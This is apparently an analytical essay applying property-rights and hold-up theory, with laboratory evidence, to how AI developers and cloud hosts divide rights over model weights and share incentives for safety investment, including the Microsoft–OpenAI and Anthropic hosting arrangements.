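Schmitz's propositions, like Hart's, follow from assumptions about how people invest and bargain, and real people may behave differently. Testing the theory on companies is hard because an effort that no court can verify is also difficult for an economist to measure. Companies also choose their own ownership arrangements, so if co-owned ventures do well, the reason may be that partners who trust each other tend to choose co-ownership. In *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, Gattai and Natale (2014) survey 24 papers on when joint control is the best arrangement. Most are theoretical, and Gattai and Natale attribute the shortage of tests largely to a lack of detailed company data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories, where economists can assign ownership and count what each participant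 invests.

### Ownership and investment in the laboratory

*On the relation between asset ownership and specific investments* (Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof, 2001) tests a simplified version of Hart's theory in which one participant invests and then bargains with another who doesn't. Asset ownership matters because it changes what the investor receives if the two fail to trade.

The effect of that payment depends on when the investor can collect it. A threat point is what a party earns while bargaining continues, and the Nash formula treats default payoffs as threat points. An outside option is what a party gets by leaving for good. A threat to leave is credible only if leaving pays more than the party's share of a deal, so an outside option worth less than that share has no effect on the bargaining.

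The earlier hold-up example treated the host's default payoff of 40 as a threat point, which was enough to make the host spend 60 on security work. This applies if the host can keep serving the model during a dispute. If it must first end the partnership, the 40 is an outside option, so the host gets only half of the 100 that the work is worth and doesn't invest. Two contracts that give the host the same rights on paper could therefore have different effects on its security spending.

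The theory predicts that raising the investor's no-trade payoff will leave investment unchanged if the payoff is a threat point, and may reduce investment if it is an outside option. Sonnemans and colleagues found this pattern when they compared treatments, but average investment was higher than predicted. Participants in the non-investing role saw high investment as fair behaviour that deserved a reward, and the investors anticipated this.

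In the follow-up paper *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle*, Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) gave the outside option to the party that doesn't invest. If the option is large enough, that party receives its value and the investor keeps the rest, so the investor should choose the efficient level of investment. Participants invested less than that, but where the theory predicted serious hold-up, the problem was milder than predicted.

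The generosity may depend on how people acquire ownership. Erlei and Siemer (2014) repeated the 2001 experiment in *Endogenous Property Rights in a Hold-up Experiment* and added treatments in which participants bid for the assets at auction. They conclude that the earlier departures from the theory depended crucially on the experimenter assigning ownership, and that their own evidence largely supports Hart. Developers and hosts negotiate over control and pay for it, so the auction is probably a better comparison than assigned ownership.

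Kusterer and Schmitz (2017), in *The Management of Innovation*, ran a larger test with 576 participants. It followed Aghion and Tirole's model of a research unit and a customer, which was also the starting point for Schmitz's own model. Both sides could invest, and they bargained over the revenue if the innovation succeeded. Aghion and Tirole worried that the customer would keep ownership even when the research unit should have it.

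Schmitz's formulas show why. Suppose the innovation is worth 1 to the customer and nothing to the research unit, both cost parameters are 1, and all the work stays in the asset. If the customer owns the innovation, the research unit does nothing and the customer earns 0.5. If the research unit owns it, each side earns 0.375, so the combined gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But the customer earns 0.125 less and will want compensation, which a research unit without cash can't pay.

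Kusterer and Schmitz found that ownership affected investments and the division of revenue, as the theory predicts. They also found that letting participants communicate made the customer's reluctance to give up ownership less of a problem.

### Equal shares against a single owner

Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt (2005) ran the experiment closest to the question of balanced investment, reported in *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*. They held eight sessions at the University of Munich with 20 to 24 students each. The students played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. Each student in a pair could invest 1 to 10 units in a joint project, and each unit cost the investor 12 and produced 22. The pair's combined gain was highest, at 200, when both invested 10.

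A sole owner received all the revenue, and the other student received a fixed payment. Under co-ownership, each student received half of the revenue. Fehr and colleagues call this joint ownership, but neither student had a veto, so it is closer to Schmitz's half shares. Unlike in Schmitz's model, the students didn't bargain again after investing.

Each unit invested in the experiment produced 22, but a co-owner got back only 11, slightly less than it cost to invest. Two selfish co-owners would therefore each invest the minimum, while a selfish sole owner would invest 10. The second student could see the first student's investment before choosing their own.

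| Ownership | Predicted investment (first, second student) | Actual investment | Predicted combined gain | Actual combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began as co-owners and stayed so | 1, 1 | 7.7, 6.7 | 20 | 144 |
| Began as co-owners, first bought out second | 10, 1 | about 10, 1.9 | 110 | about 117 |
| Second began as sole owner, gave away half | 1, 1 | 8.9, 6.5 | 20 | 154 |
| Second began as sole owner and stayed so | 1, 10 | 1.3, 10 | 110 | 113 |

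The theory was almost exactly right about sole ownership but badly wrong about shared ownership. Co-owners who started with half each invested fairly evenly, at 77 and 67 per cent of the first-best level, and together they earned more than pairs with a sole owner. Most students seemed to realise that sharing paid more, as those who began as sole owners gave away half in 81 per cent of cases. They earned 91 on average when they did and 55 when they didn't.

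Shared ownership worked because the second student tended to match the first student's investment. Among pairs that began as co-owners, the second student invested about 0.89 of a unit more for each extra unit the first invested, so even a selfish first student profited from investing the maximum. But 28 per cent of the second students invested the minimum. Fehr and colleagues argue that a mixture of selfish and fair-minded people explains the results. If everyone were fair-minded, ownership would make no difference, and if everyone were selfish, sole ownership would do better.

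Being fair also cost less under co-ownership. A co-owner who matched a partner's unit lost only 1 and gave the partner 11, while a student on a fixed payment lost the full 12. The experiment shows that goodwill can close a small gap between private cost and private return. It gives much less reason to expect a host to pay for security work that costs several times what the host gets back.

Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2009), in *Incentive Compatible Contracts?*, also found that some people in a hold-up situation cooperate only if others do. They point out that putting one party in charge could then reduce welfare if the resulting division seems unfair. Hart's original theory leaves out this disadvantage of sole ownership.

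### Contracts as reference points

Hart and Moore later built a theory around a similar idea. Gattai and Natale explain that it drops the assumption that renegotiation always goes smoothly. Each party can do the other small favours that the contract doesn't require and that involve no sacrifice, such as choosing a convenient delivery time. In a cloud partnership, an early warning about a suspicious login might be one such favour. People do these favours when they feel well treated, and they judge their treatment by the terms of the original contract, which is their reference point. If one party forces a change in the price, the other feels cheated and stops helping.

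Suppose a developer agrees to pay a host 60 for a service that is worth 100 to the developer and costs the host 20. Each gains 40. Reopening the price would damage the relationship and cut their combined gain from 80 to 60. If neither has an alternative, each could expect only 30 from renegotiating, so both keep to the contract.

Now suppose the host finds another use for its assets that would earn it 50. It could renegotiate and get that 50 plus half of the remaining 10, or 55 in all. This is more than 40, so it reopens the price, and the two companies together lose 20. A price between 75 and 95 would have prevented the dispute, but they could not have known that when they signed.

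In a 2009 paper, Hart uses this reasoning to make a new case for vetoes. If neither party can use the asset elsewhere without the other's consent, their alternatives change less and they are more likely to keep the original price. The argument works best when the value of the partnership is steady. If that value changes a lot, it may be better to give the asset to the party most exposed to the changes, provided that party's alternatives rise and fall with the value of the deal.

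The results of one treatment in the Munich experiment fit the idea that failed negotiations harm cooperation. Students who began as co-owners could offer to sell their half, and if the partner refused, both remained co-owners. After a refusal, the would-be sellers invested 3.9 on average, compared with 6.1 among students who had made no offer. Their partners invested 6.3, compared with 7.0 among the partners of students who had made no offer. Resentment is one possible explanation, but selfish students may also have been more likely to try to sell. The average rejected price was 161, but a buyer whose partner then invested the minimum could expect to earn only 122 before subtracting the price.

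More sophisticated contracts may not help with the hold-up problem. Maskin designed a procedure that would solve it if everyone were fully rational. Erlei and Ross tested a simplified version in the laboratory in *Bounded Rationality As an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem* and found that participants did worse with it than without it. Their result supports Hart's focus on simple ownership rights, since an ideal contract is of little use when people don't follow its logic.

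### Drug alliances and joint ventures

Biotechnology alliances are among the closest real-world parallels to an AI partnership. A small research company has specialised knowledge, and a larger company provides money and often sells the product. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, used case studies and contract data to examine which company gets control rights. An earlier version, *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (1997), reports a sample of 200 contracts.

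Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that the parties will assign control to maximise the value of the final product, as long as the research company has enough money. Lerner and Merges found that research companies with more money did receive more control rights. The evidence on how control varies with project stage fitted the theory less well.

Simple bargaining power would also produce the result about money, because a company about to run out of cash will accept bad terms on almost everything, including control. The study covers who receives control but not how hard each side then works, so it supports one step of the theory without testing whether ownership affects investment.

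A financing company may also worry that the researchers will spend its money on other projects. Lerner and Malmendier model this problem with the property-rights theory in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*. If the financing company can't prove what the researchers are doing, the best contract lets it end the agreement and keep broad rights to the abandoned project. A host that funds safety research at a developer could face the same problem, because the researchers' time is equally useful for building the next model.

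Joint ventures give some evidence on whether companies treat shares and control separately. Gattai and Natale describe a study by Bai, Tao and Wu of more than 200 joint-venture contracts with a Chinese partner. Many decisions required unanimity or a qualified majority, regardless of how the partners had divided the equity. Bai and colleagues explain this with a model in which a controlling partner can use the asset for private benefit in ways that harm the venture. Even a large share of the profits may not deter the controlling partner, so the other partner needs a veto before it will invest.

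Schmitz's comparison of shares and vetoes leaves out this reason for vetoes, because the parties in his model have no such private benefits. The reason could apply to model weights if, for example, a host with control could use the weights to improve its own competing products.

Gattai and Natale (2012), in *What Makes a Joint-Venture*, sent a questionnaire to every Italian company operating in China, and 60 per cent replied. The ventures' control arrangements matched most theoretical predictions about when partners should share control. This is encouraging, but companies may choose vetoes for reasons that a questionnaire doesn't capture, and the survey doesn't measure what the partners would have invested under another arrangement.

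### How far the evidence applies to AI companies

The theory's best-supported prediction is the basic one, that ownership changes how much people invest and how they divide the proceeds. Several experiments with different rules and participants found this effect. The evidence for the theory's ranking of ownership arrangements is much weaker, because concerns about fairness can reverse that ranking.

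Schmitz's main results on shares are mathematical, and nobody appears to have tested them directly. They include the surprising claim that the party with less use for an asset should sometimes own most of it. Fehr and colleagues compared a half share with all or nothing, so their data can't show whether 60 per cent would have been better than 50. The students in their experiment were equally productive and valued the project equally. The experiment also didn't vary how much of the work stayed in the asset, and in Schmitz's model that can change which party should hold the larger share.

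Fairness may also work differently between companies. The Munich students could see exactly how much their partners had invested. A developer may have a good impression of its host's security team, but it can't measure the team's effort exactly, and it can't match investment it doesn't notice. Managers also spend their shareholders' money, which may make them less willing to return a favour at a loss. But the students never knowingly met the same partner twice, while a developer and its host may work together for years. Cooperation could then be profitable even for purely selfish companies, as in Halonen-Akatwijuka's model of repeated dealings.

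The biotechnology evidence applies most directly to a young developer that needs a host's money to train its models. If the same pattern holds in AI, developers should win more control over their weights as they become richer, whether or not that improves either side's investment in safety. Leading developers are far less short of cash than a typical biotechnology start-up, so their contracts may differ considerably from those Lerner and Merges studied.

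## Does any developer share ownership of its weights with a cloud host?

No leading AI developer has announced an agreement to split ownership of its weights with a cloud host, through either mutual vetoes or shares of the kind Schmitz describes. Microsoft comes closest, with a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes, and Anthropic's published contracts with them cover finance and computing capacity rather than weights.

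A contract can separate the rights involved in owning a model. A company may hold a copy of the weights without permission to run it, or run a model without permission to modify it. Other separable rights include licensing the weights, excluding others from them, stopping a deployment and collecting income from it. A host could hold several of these rights and still not own the weights in Hart's sense, because the developer decides everything the contract doesn't cover.

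In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the hosts had gained equity, claims on revenue, and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The companies have since signed new agreements that change many of these terms.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

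Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and in 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. By April 2026, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had spent several years as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The new terms extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft held a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts.

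Under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, last through 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), if that happens sooner. OpenAI excludes "model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" from its definition of research IP, and states in the same sentence that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". Microsoft's access to the weights therefore lasts longer than its access to the methods used to develop them. Some press accounts misread the exclusion to mean that Microsoft has no rights to the weights.

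Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use may be an exception. OpenAI counts them as research IP, so Microsoft could lose its rights to them by the end of 2030. It isn't clear whether Microsoft would also lose its rights to their weights.

The October terms also allowed OpenAI to sell API access, which lets other companies' software use its models, only on Azure, except to US national security customers. They gave OpenAI permission to release the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests that it had lacked this permission before. Microsoft's position resembled a partial veto, because OpenAI could improve its weights as it liked but needed Microsoft's consent to offer them through a rival cloud's API.

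On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amendment that removed this exclusivity. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Some press reports in July 2026 wrongly presented these terms as new.

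The amendment also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, whether or not it builds AGI, but the total is now capped. If the payments reach the cap early, further OpenAI sales will not increase them, and Microsoft will have one less reason to help make the models safe enough to sell.

Since April, OpenAI and Microsoft have each been able to use the models without the other's consent. The arrangement now looks less like one in which each can veto the other's use and more like the case Rosenkranz and Schmitz model, in which two firms can both use a patent freely. But their positions are still unequal, because OpenAI can license the weights to others and Microsoft's rights expire.

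OpenAI had started using other hosts before the amendment. Foley reports that OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, also became the only outside cloud that may distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. An exclusive right to distribute one product is much narrower than a right over the models underneath it. Nothing in the terms Foley reports lets Amazon keep, inspect or alter the weights.

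### Anthropic's hosts are also its shareholders

Anthropic disclosed much more about its hosts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 as it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The filing set out the structure, and later amendments updated the figures. The table combines the spending commitments reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) with the ownership projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

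| Host | Cloud agreement signed | Anthropic's minimum spending | Runs until | Projected stake after listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | 13.7% |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | 14.7% |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Not reported |

Microsoft's stake is probably much smaller than the other two. Nolan (2026) reports that it committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025.

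These stakes bring very little control. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. The founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, kept these terms. Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

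The investment agreements also limit how much of Anthropic the hosts can own. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports caps of 12 per cent for Amazon and 14.99 per cent for Google, and says each investor can waive its own. Amazon's projected stake of 14.7 per cent is above its cap, possibly because Amazon has waived the cap or because the cap counts shares differently from the projection.

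The caps do little to limit a host's financial exposure, because money that can't convert into shares stays in interest-free notes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) found that Amazon valued its notes and shares at $238.7 billion three months later, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. A safety failure that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would therefore cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper, compared with the average of about $11 billion a year that the cloud agreement guarantees it.

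The cloud agreements themselves give the hosts weaker incentives. Anthropic owes the minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", and it can end an agreement only if the host fails to fix a serious breach, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Like the termination fee discussed earlier, these payments make the host richer without giving it a reason to invest.

The minimums also protect the hosts from some of the consequences of poor safety. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. If many of them left after a security failure, Anthropic would still owe the hosts the minimum, unless the failure counted as a serious breach. Anthropic can more easily leave SpaceXAI, which supplies up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity. From early 2027, either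 company can cancel those agreements on 90 days' notice.

The hosts also earn fees that grow with Anthropic's sales. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic contracts directly with customers who use its model, Claude, through a cloud platform, and pays the platform a fee. Such sales produced about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. These fees give a host some reason to keep customers confident in Claude. But all three hosts also sell competing models, so they may recover part of the loss if a customer switches.

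Some of the hosts' leverage comes from their role as lenders. Zinner reports that Amazon can recover $6.2 billion of older loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon will also provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Google's further funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. None of the conditions Zinner reports concerns safety or security.

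Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits Anthropic published with its October filing. They include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease and a credit agreement, but no contract for hosting or licensing weights. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including prices and the targets that unlock funding. Some contract presumably covers the weights, because Claude runs on three clouds and a machine must load a model's weights to run it. But the exhibits do not show who controls those copies or what happens to them when an agreement ends.

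### Weights that can't leave Azure

In November 2026, Microsoft began offering customers licenses to the weights of its own MAI models. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that customers may run the models only in Azure. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that customers can adapt a model and run it in their own part of Azure, but that Microsoft doesn't publish the weights.

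Microsoft is both the developer and the cloud host here, so the offer doesn't divide a model between the two roles. But it shows that a weights licence can add little to a customer's bargaining power. A customer that has spent months adapting a model can't move the result to another cloud. If it falls out with Microsoft and loses access to Azure, its default payoff from that work is zero, even with the licence. In Hart's theory, this weakens the customer's incentive to do the work, including any testing or extra safeguards that no contract requires.

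### Who holds each right

The next table lists the rights in each partnership as of late 2026. "Undisclosed" means that neither the announcements nor the published accounts of the contracts establish who holds the right. If no contract term transfers a right, the table assigns it to the developer.

| Right | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and OpenAI | Anthropic and its three hosts | Microsoft and MAI customers |
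|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a copy | OpenAI; Microsoft's licence covers weights | OpenAI; Amazon's terms undisclosed | Anthropic; hosts' terms undisclosed | Microsoft; customer only inside Azure |
| Run the model | Both, Microsoft through 2032 | OpenAI; Amazon distributes Frontier | Anthropic; hosts offer Claude for a fee | Both, customer only in Azure |
| Modify it | OpenAI; Microsoft probably | OpenAI; Amazon undisclosed | Anthropic; hosts undisclosed | Both |
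| License it to others | OpenAI; Microsoft undisclosed | OpenAI; Amazon undisclosed | Anthropic; hosts undisclosed | Microsoft; customer undisclosed |
| Exclude others | OpenAI, but it can't exclude Microsoft through 2032 | OpenAI; AWS is the only outside cloud for Frontier | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Stop deployment | Each for its own services; power over the other's undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
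| Take income | OpenAI; Microsoft through shares and capped payments | OpenAI; Amazon as an investor | Anthropic; hosts through fees and shares | Microsoft; customer's terms undisclosed |

Microsoft can probably modify OpenAI's models, because its rights include the code for fine-tuning (training a finished model further). The October 2025 terms also limited how much computing power Microsoft could use if it tried to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology. That limit would have been unnecessary if Microsoft could only run the models as OpenAI delivered them.

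The right to stop a deployment would matter most in an emergency. OpenAI can withdraw a dangerous model from its own services, but the public terms don't show whether it could make Microsoft stop running a licensed copy. Microsoft can presumably refuse to run a model in Azure, but since April it has had no announced right to keep OpenAI from offering that model on another cloud. Under joint ownership in Hart's sense, either company could stop its own deployments and the other's.

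### Licence, equity and custody compared with ownership

Physical custody gives a host the weakest claim to the weights. The host owns the data centre and can cut off access by switching off its machines, but without a licence it has no right to run the model for itself. Hart and Moore's example of a yacht whose hull and galley have different owners is a fair comparison if the developer can't find another data centre and the host can't find another model. In practice, OpenAI has agreements with at least three clouds, and Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool". The more easily a developer can move its models, the less bargaining power custody gives the host.

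An equity stake without votes, such as Amazon's in Anthropic, isn't ownership in Hart's sense, but it can still affect bargaining. If talks break down and the developer carries on alone, the host receives part of whatever the developer earns.

A licence that stays in force when the parties fall out comes much closer to ownership. Microsoft doesn't own OpenAI's weights in Hart's sense, because it can't stop OpenAI or OpenAI's other partners from using them. But it can earn money from the models without reaching a new deal with OpenAI, which gives it a default payoff much as ownership would.

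The earlier hold-up example shows how much each of these is worth. The host can spend 60 on protecting the weights, which adds 100 to what the two companies can earn together. Suppose a licence would let the host earn 40 of that 100 alone, and the host's stake is 27 per cent, as Microsoft's was in October 2025. The amount the host receives also depends on what the protection would be worth to the developer if the companies parted. The table shows how much of the 100 the host receives if that value is either nothing or 40.

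| What the host has | Worth nothing to the developer alone | Worth 40 to the developer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Custody only | 50 | 30 |
| Custody and a 27% stake | 50 | 40.8 |
| Custody and a licence | 70 | 50 |
| Custody, a licence and a 27% stake | 70 | 60.8 |

The host invests only if it receives more than 60. If the developer could earn 40 alone, the host's shares would bring it 10.8 of that. Agreement adds another 60, which the two sides split equally under the same bargaining rule as before, so the host receives 10.8 + 30 = 40.8. If the developer could earn nothing alone, the stake makes no difference, because both sides take the shares into account when they set the price.

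A licence is therefore enough to make the host invest in protections that are useful only in its own data centre. If the developer can take the protections to another cloud, the host needs both a licence and a stake, and even then it barely covers its costs. The April 2026 amendment moved Microsoft and OpenAI towards this second case (the right-hand column), because OpenAI can now take its API business to other clouds, along with any protections that travel with the weights.

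A stake works differently if the companies have fixed their prices and don't renegotiate, because the host then keeps its share of any gain to the developer. In the example, a 27 per cent stake would bring the host at most 27, which is far below the cost of 60 but could cover cheaper work. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic runs until 2036, so fixed prices may describe their partnership better than continual bargaining.

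A licence also differs from a share in Schmitz's model because two companies with copies of the same weights can both use all of them after a split. Competition would reduce what each earns, so the closest equivalent to a share may be the part of the business each company would keep. If Microsoft expected to keep 30 per cent, the licence would work roughly like a 30 per cent share of the weights. But no contract sets that figure, and Microsoft's loss of exclusivity has probably lowered it.

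A licence that expires also does less to encourage investment as its end date approaches. Suppose the 40 that the host could earn alone is 8 a year for five years. With two years left, the host could earn only 16 alone, which is less than the 20 it needs to justify the investment, even if both companies expect to renew. Microsoft's incentive to do long-lasting security work on OpenAI's models should therefore weaken as 2032 approaches, unless the companies extend the agreement.

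## Are weights physical capital and researchers' know-how human capital?

How a licence or an ownership share affects a company's incentives depends on whether its safety work is physical or human capital. The work is physical capital if a holder of the weights could still use it after the developer and the host stopped working together, and human capital if it would leave with the people who did it.

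Some safety work fits neither description because it is part of another asset, such as a separate filter or the host's data centre. Schmitz's model contains only one asset, so this work has to be analysed separately.

### What a holder of the weights could still use

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, for instance by refusing dangerous requests. It changes the weights, so anyone with a copy can use the result without the people who did the training. This makes the result the clearest case of physical capital. But the weights don't include the training data, the code or the many small decisions about what to try. A host that kept the weights could go on running the trained model, but it might not be able to train the next one equally well. It could also undo some of the training, since fine-tuning can often remove a model's refusals.

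Misuse filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check users' requests and the main model's answers. A host that kept only the main weights would lose these filters. Hart and Moore's example of the hull and the galley suggests that whoever holds the model should also hold the filter. A filter designed for one model is useless without it, so its maker gives up nothing it could have used alone. But this argument assumes that the developer's know-how is human capital. If that know-how stays in the filter, a host that owned both the model and the filter could use it without the developer, who would then have less reason to improve the filter.

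Evaluation means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure. Companies can store test questions and scripts, but knowing which dangers to look for and how to recognise a misleading result is a skill that employees take with them when they leave. That skill may also be less exposed to hold-up than Schmitz's model implies. Schmitz assumes that all investment is specific to the asset, whereas a good evaluator can often test another company's models just as well.

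Incident response depends on people at both companies, because the host can see activity on its machines and the developer understands the model. Work that is useful only when the companies cooperate raises their joint value but not either company's default payoff. Each company then gets half of the return and invests half of its first-best amount, whoever owns the weights.

| Safety work | Where most of it ends up | What a holder of the weights keeps after a split |
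|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The weights | The trained behaviour, but not the recipe |
| Misuse filters | Separate software | Nothing, unless it also holds the filters |
| Evaluation skill | People | Old results and any test files it has |
| Incident response | People at both companies | Its own staff, logs and written plans |
| Data-centre security | The host's buildings, machines and networks | Everything if it is the host, nothing if it moves to another cloud |

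Treating weights as physical capital and researchers' know-how as human capital therefore works for alignment training and evaluation, but it leaves out much of what the host does.

### When only one side's work stays in the weights

A developer that does a lot of alignment training has a larger embodied fraction, λ, than a host whose contribution is mostly its security team's knowledge. Nobody appears to have measured λ for any kind of safety work, so the values here are only illustrations. Suppose that both valuations and both cost parameters are 1, that all the developer's work stays in the weights (λ_A = 1) and that all the host's work is know-how about protecting them (λ_B = 0). Schmitz's formulas then give these results:

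| Developer's share | Developer, % of first best | Host, % of first best | Combined gain (first best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 0.88 |
| 80% (best) | 80 | 60 | 0.90 |
| 67% (balanced) | 67 | 67 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0.84 |
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Two vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0.75 |

At the best share, the developer invests 0.8 and the host 0.6. The developer should own more because each extra point of ownership affects its investment twice as much as the host's. The extra point increases the developer's reward and shrinks its penalty, whereas the host has no penalty.

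If the developer's work is know-how and the host's stays in the weights, the results reverse. The developer's best share is 20 per cent, and the developer invests 0.6 and the host 0.8. This might describe a host whose engineers build tamper protection into the model file while the developer mainly contributes skill at evaluation.

A real developer does both alignment training and evaluation. If half of the developer's work stays in the weights and none of the host's does, the developer's best share is about 69 per cent. The developer then invests 77 per cent of its first-best amount, and the host 65 per cent. With λ_B at zero, the developer's best share ranges from 50 per cent when λ_A is zero to 80 per cent when λ_A is 1. On these assumptions, the host should always have a substantial stake in the weights, even if it never works on the model.

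Schmitz cites one piece of field evidence for giving more ownership to the party whose work stays in the asset. Zhao and Zhu's 1998 study of joint ventures in China found that foreign partners tended to own larger shares in industries that required more skill. This fits the theory if the foreign partners mostly supplied money for equipment and local workers supplied the skill. But the foreign partners may also have insisted on larger shares to protect their technology.

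### Security that belongs to the data centre

Much of a host's security work improves an asset the host owns. Stronger access controls or better network monitoring protect every customer in the data centre, so the host keeps most of the benefit if one developer leaves. Hold-up affects only the part of the benefit that depends on that developer.

In the earlier hold-up example, a project cost the host 60 and was worth 100, all of it within the partnership, and the host got back only 50. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 comes from other customers, who will pay more for a safer cloud. The host keeps that 80 and half of the remaining 20, or 90 in all, so it invests without owning any of the weights. With these numbers, the host would invest if more than 20 came from other customers.

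The host's work is most exposed to hold-up when it is done for one developer alone, because it is worth little to other customers. For example, the host might limit which of its employees can copy a particular model, or learn what normal traffic to that model looks like so that it can spot theft. A host could therefore have excellent general security and still underinvest in the protections that matter most for frontier weights.

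Hart and Moore's rule that complementary assets should have a single owner doesn't require one company to own both the weights and the data centre, because developers can use several clouds and hosts can run other models. Giving the developer the data centre would also weaken the host's incentive to protect its other customers.

The rule comes closer to fitting a site built for one developer, especially while computing capacity is scarce. But the chips would keep most of their value if they could run another company's models.

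Some of the developer's work may go into the host's data centres. OpenAI's October 2025 terms exclude intellectual property about data-centre hardware and software from "research IP", so Microsoft keeps its rights to it. If OpenAI engineers invent a safer way to store weights in Azure, Microsoft can probably keep using it after a split. By the theory's test, their work is also an investment in physical capital, but in an asset that OpenAI doesn't own.

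### Copies that both companies can use

A developer that gives its host a copy of the weights still has the original, so the companies' holdings are more like two assets than shares of one. Schmitz mentions that when there are two identical assets, giving each party a half share is equivalent to giving each party one asset. Two copies of a model differ from two such assets because copying adds little value if both companies want to sell to the same customers.

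The difference matters most when the companies have separate customers. Suppose that each unit of safety work is worth 0.5 among the developer's customers and 0.5 among the host's, and that neither company can reach the other's customers alone. The cost function is the same as above, so the first best is for each company to invest 1. The table extends Schmitz's reasoning to this case and shows each company's investment as a percentage of the first best.

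| Where the work ends up | Only the developer has the weights (developer, host) | Host also has a copy (developer, host) |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' work is know-how | 75, 50 | 75, 75 |
| Both companies' work stays in the weights | 75, 25 | 50, 50 |
| Developer's stays in the weights, host's is know-how | 75, 50 | 50, 75 |

When all the work is know-how, giving the host a copy strengthens the host's incentive without weakening the developer's. This cannot happen in Schmitz's original model, because the host's share can grow only if the developer's shrinks. In the last row, the copy only moves effort from the developer to the host, and the combined gain stays the same. Giving the host a copy is therefore least attractive when the developer's main contribution is alignment training.

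The advantage shrinks if the companies would compete after a split. If each expected price competition to cut its earnings to 0.3 per unit of work, and all their work was know-how, each would invest 65 per cent of the first-best level. Microsoft and OpenAI sell to many of the same businesses, so they probably fall somewhere between having separate customers and competing fully.

### When researchers can move to the host

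Schmitz also assumes in the formulas that each party keeps its know-how after a split. But know-how belongs to individual researchers, who may go to work for the host.

OpenAI came close to losing most of its staff to Microsoft in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board members left.

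OpenAI's board controlled the weights throughout, but this gave it little bargaining power against employees who could all leave at once. The case resembles Hart's example of a mine with an irreplaceable manager. Microsoft made the threat to leave more credible because it already had a licence to OpenAI's models and the computing power to run them. Since the staff never moved, nobody knows how much of their know-how would have survived the change of employer, or how well OpenAI would have managed with the weights and a new team.

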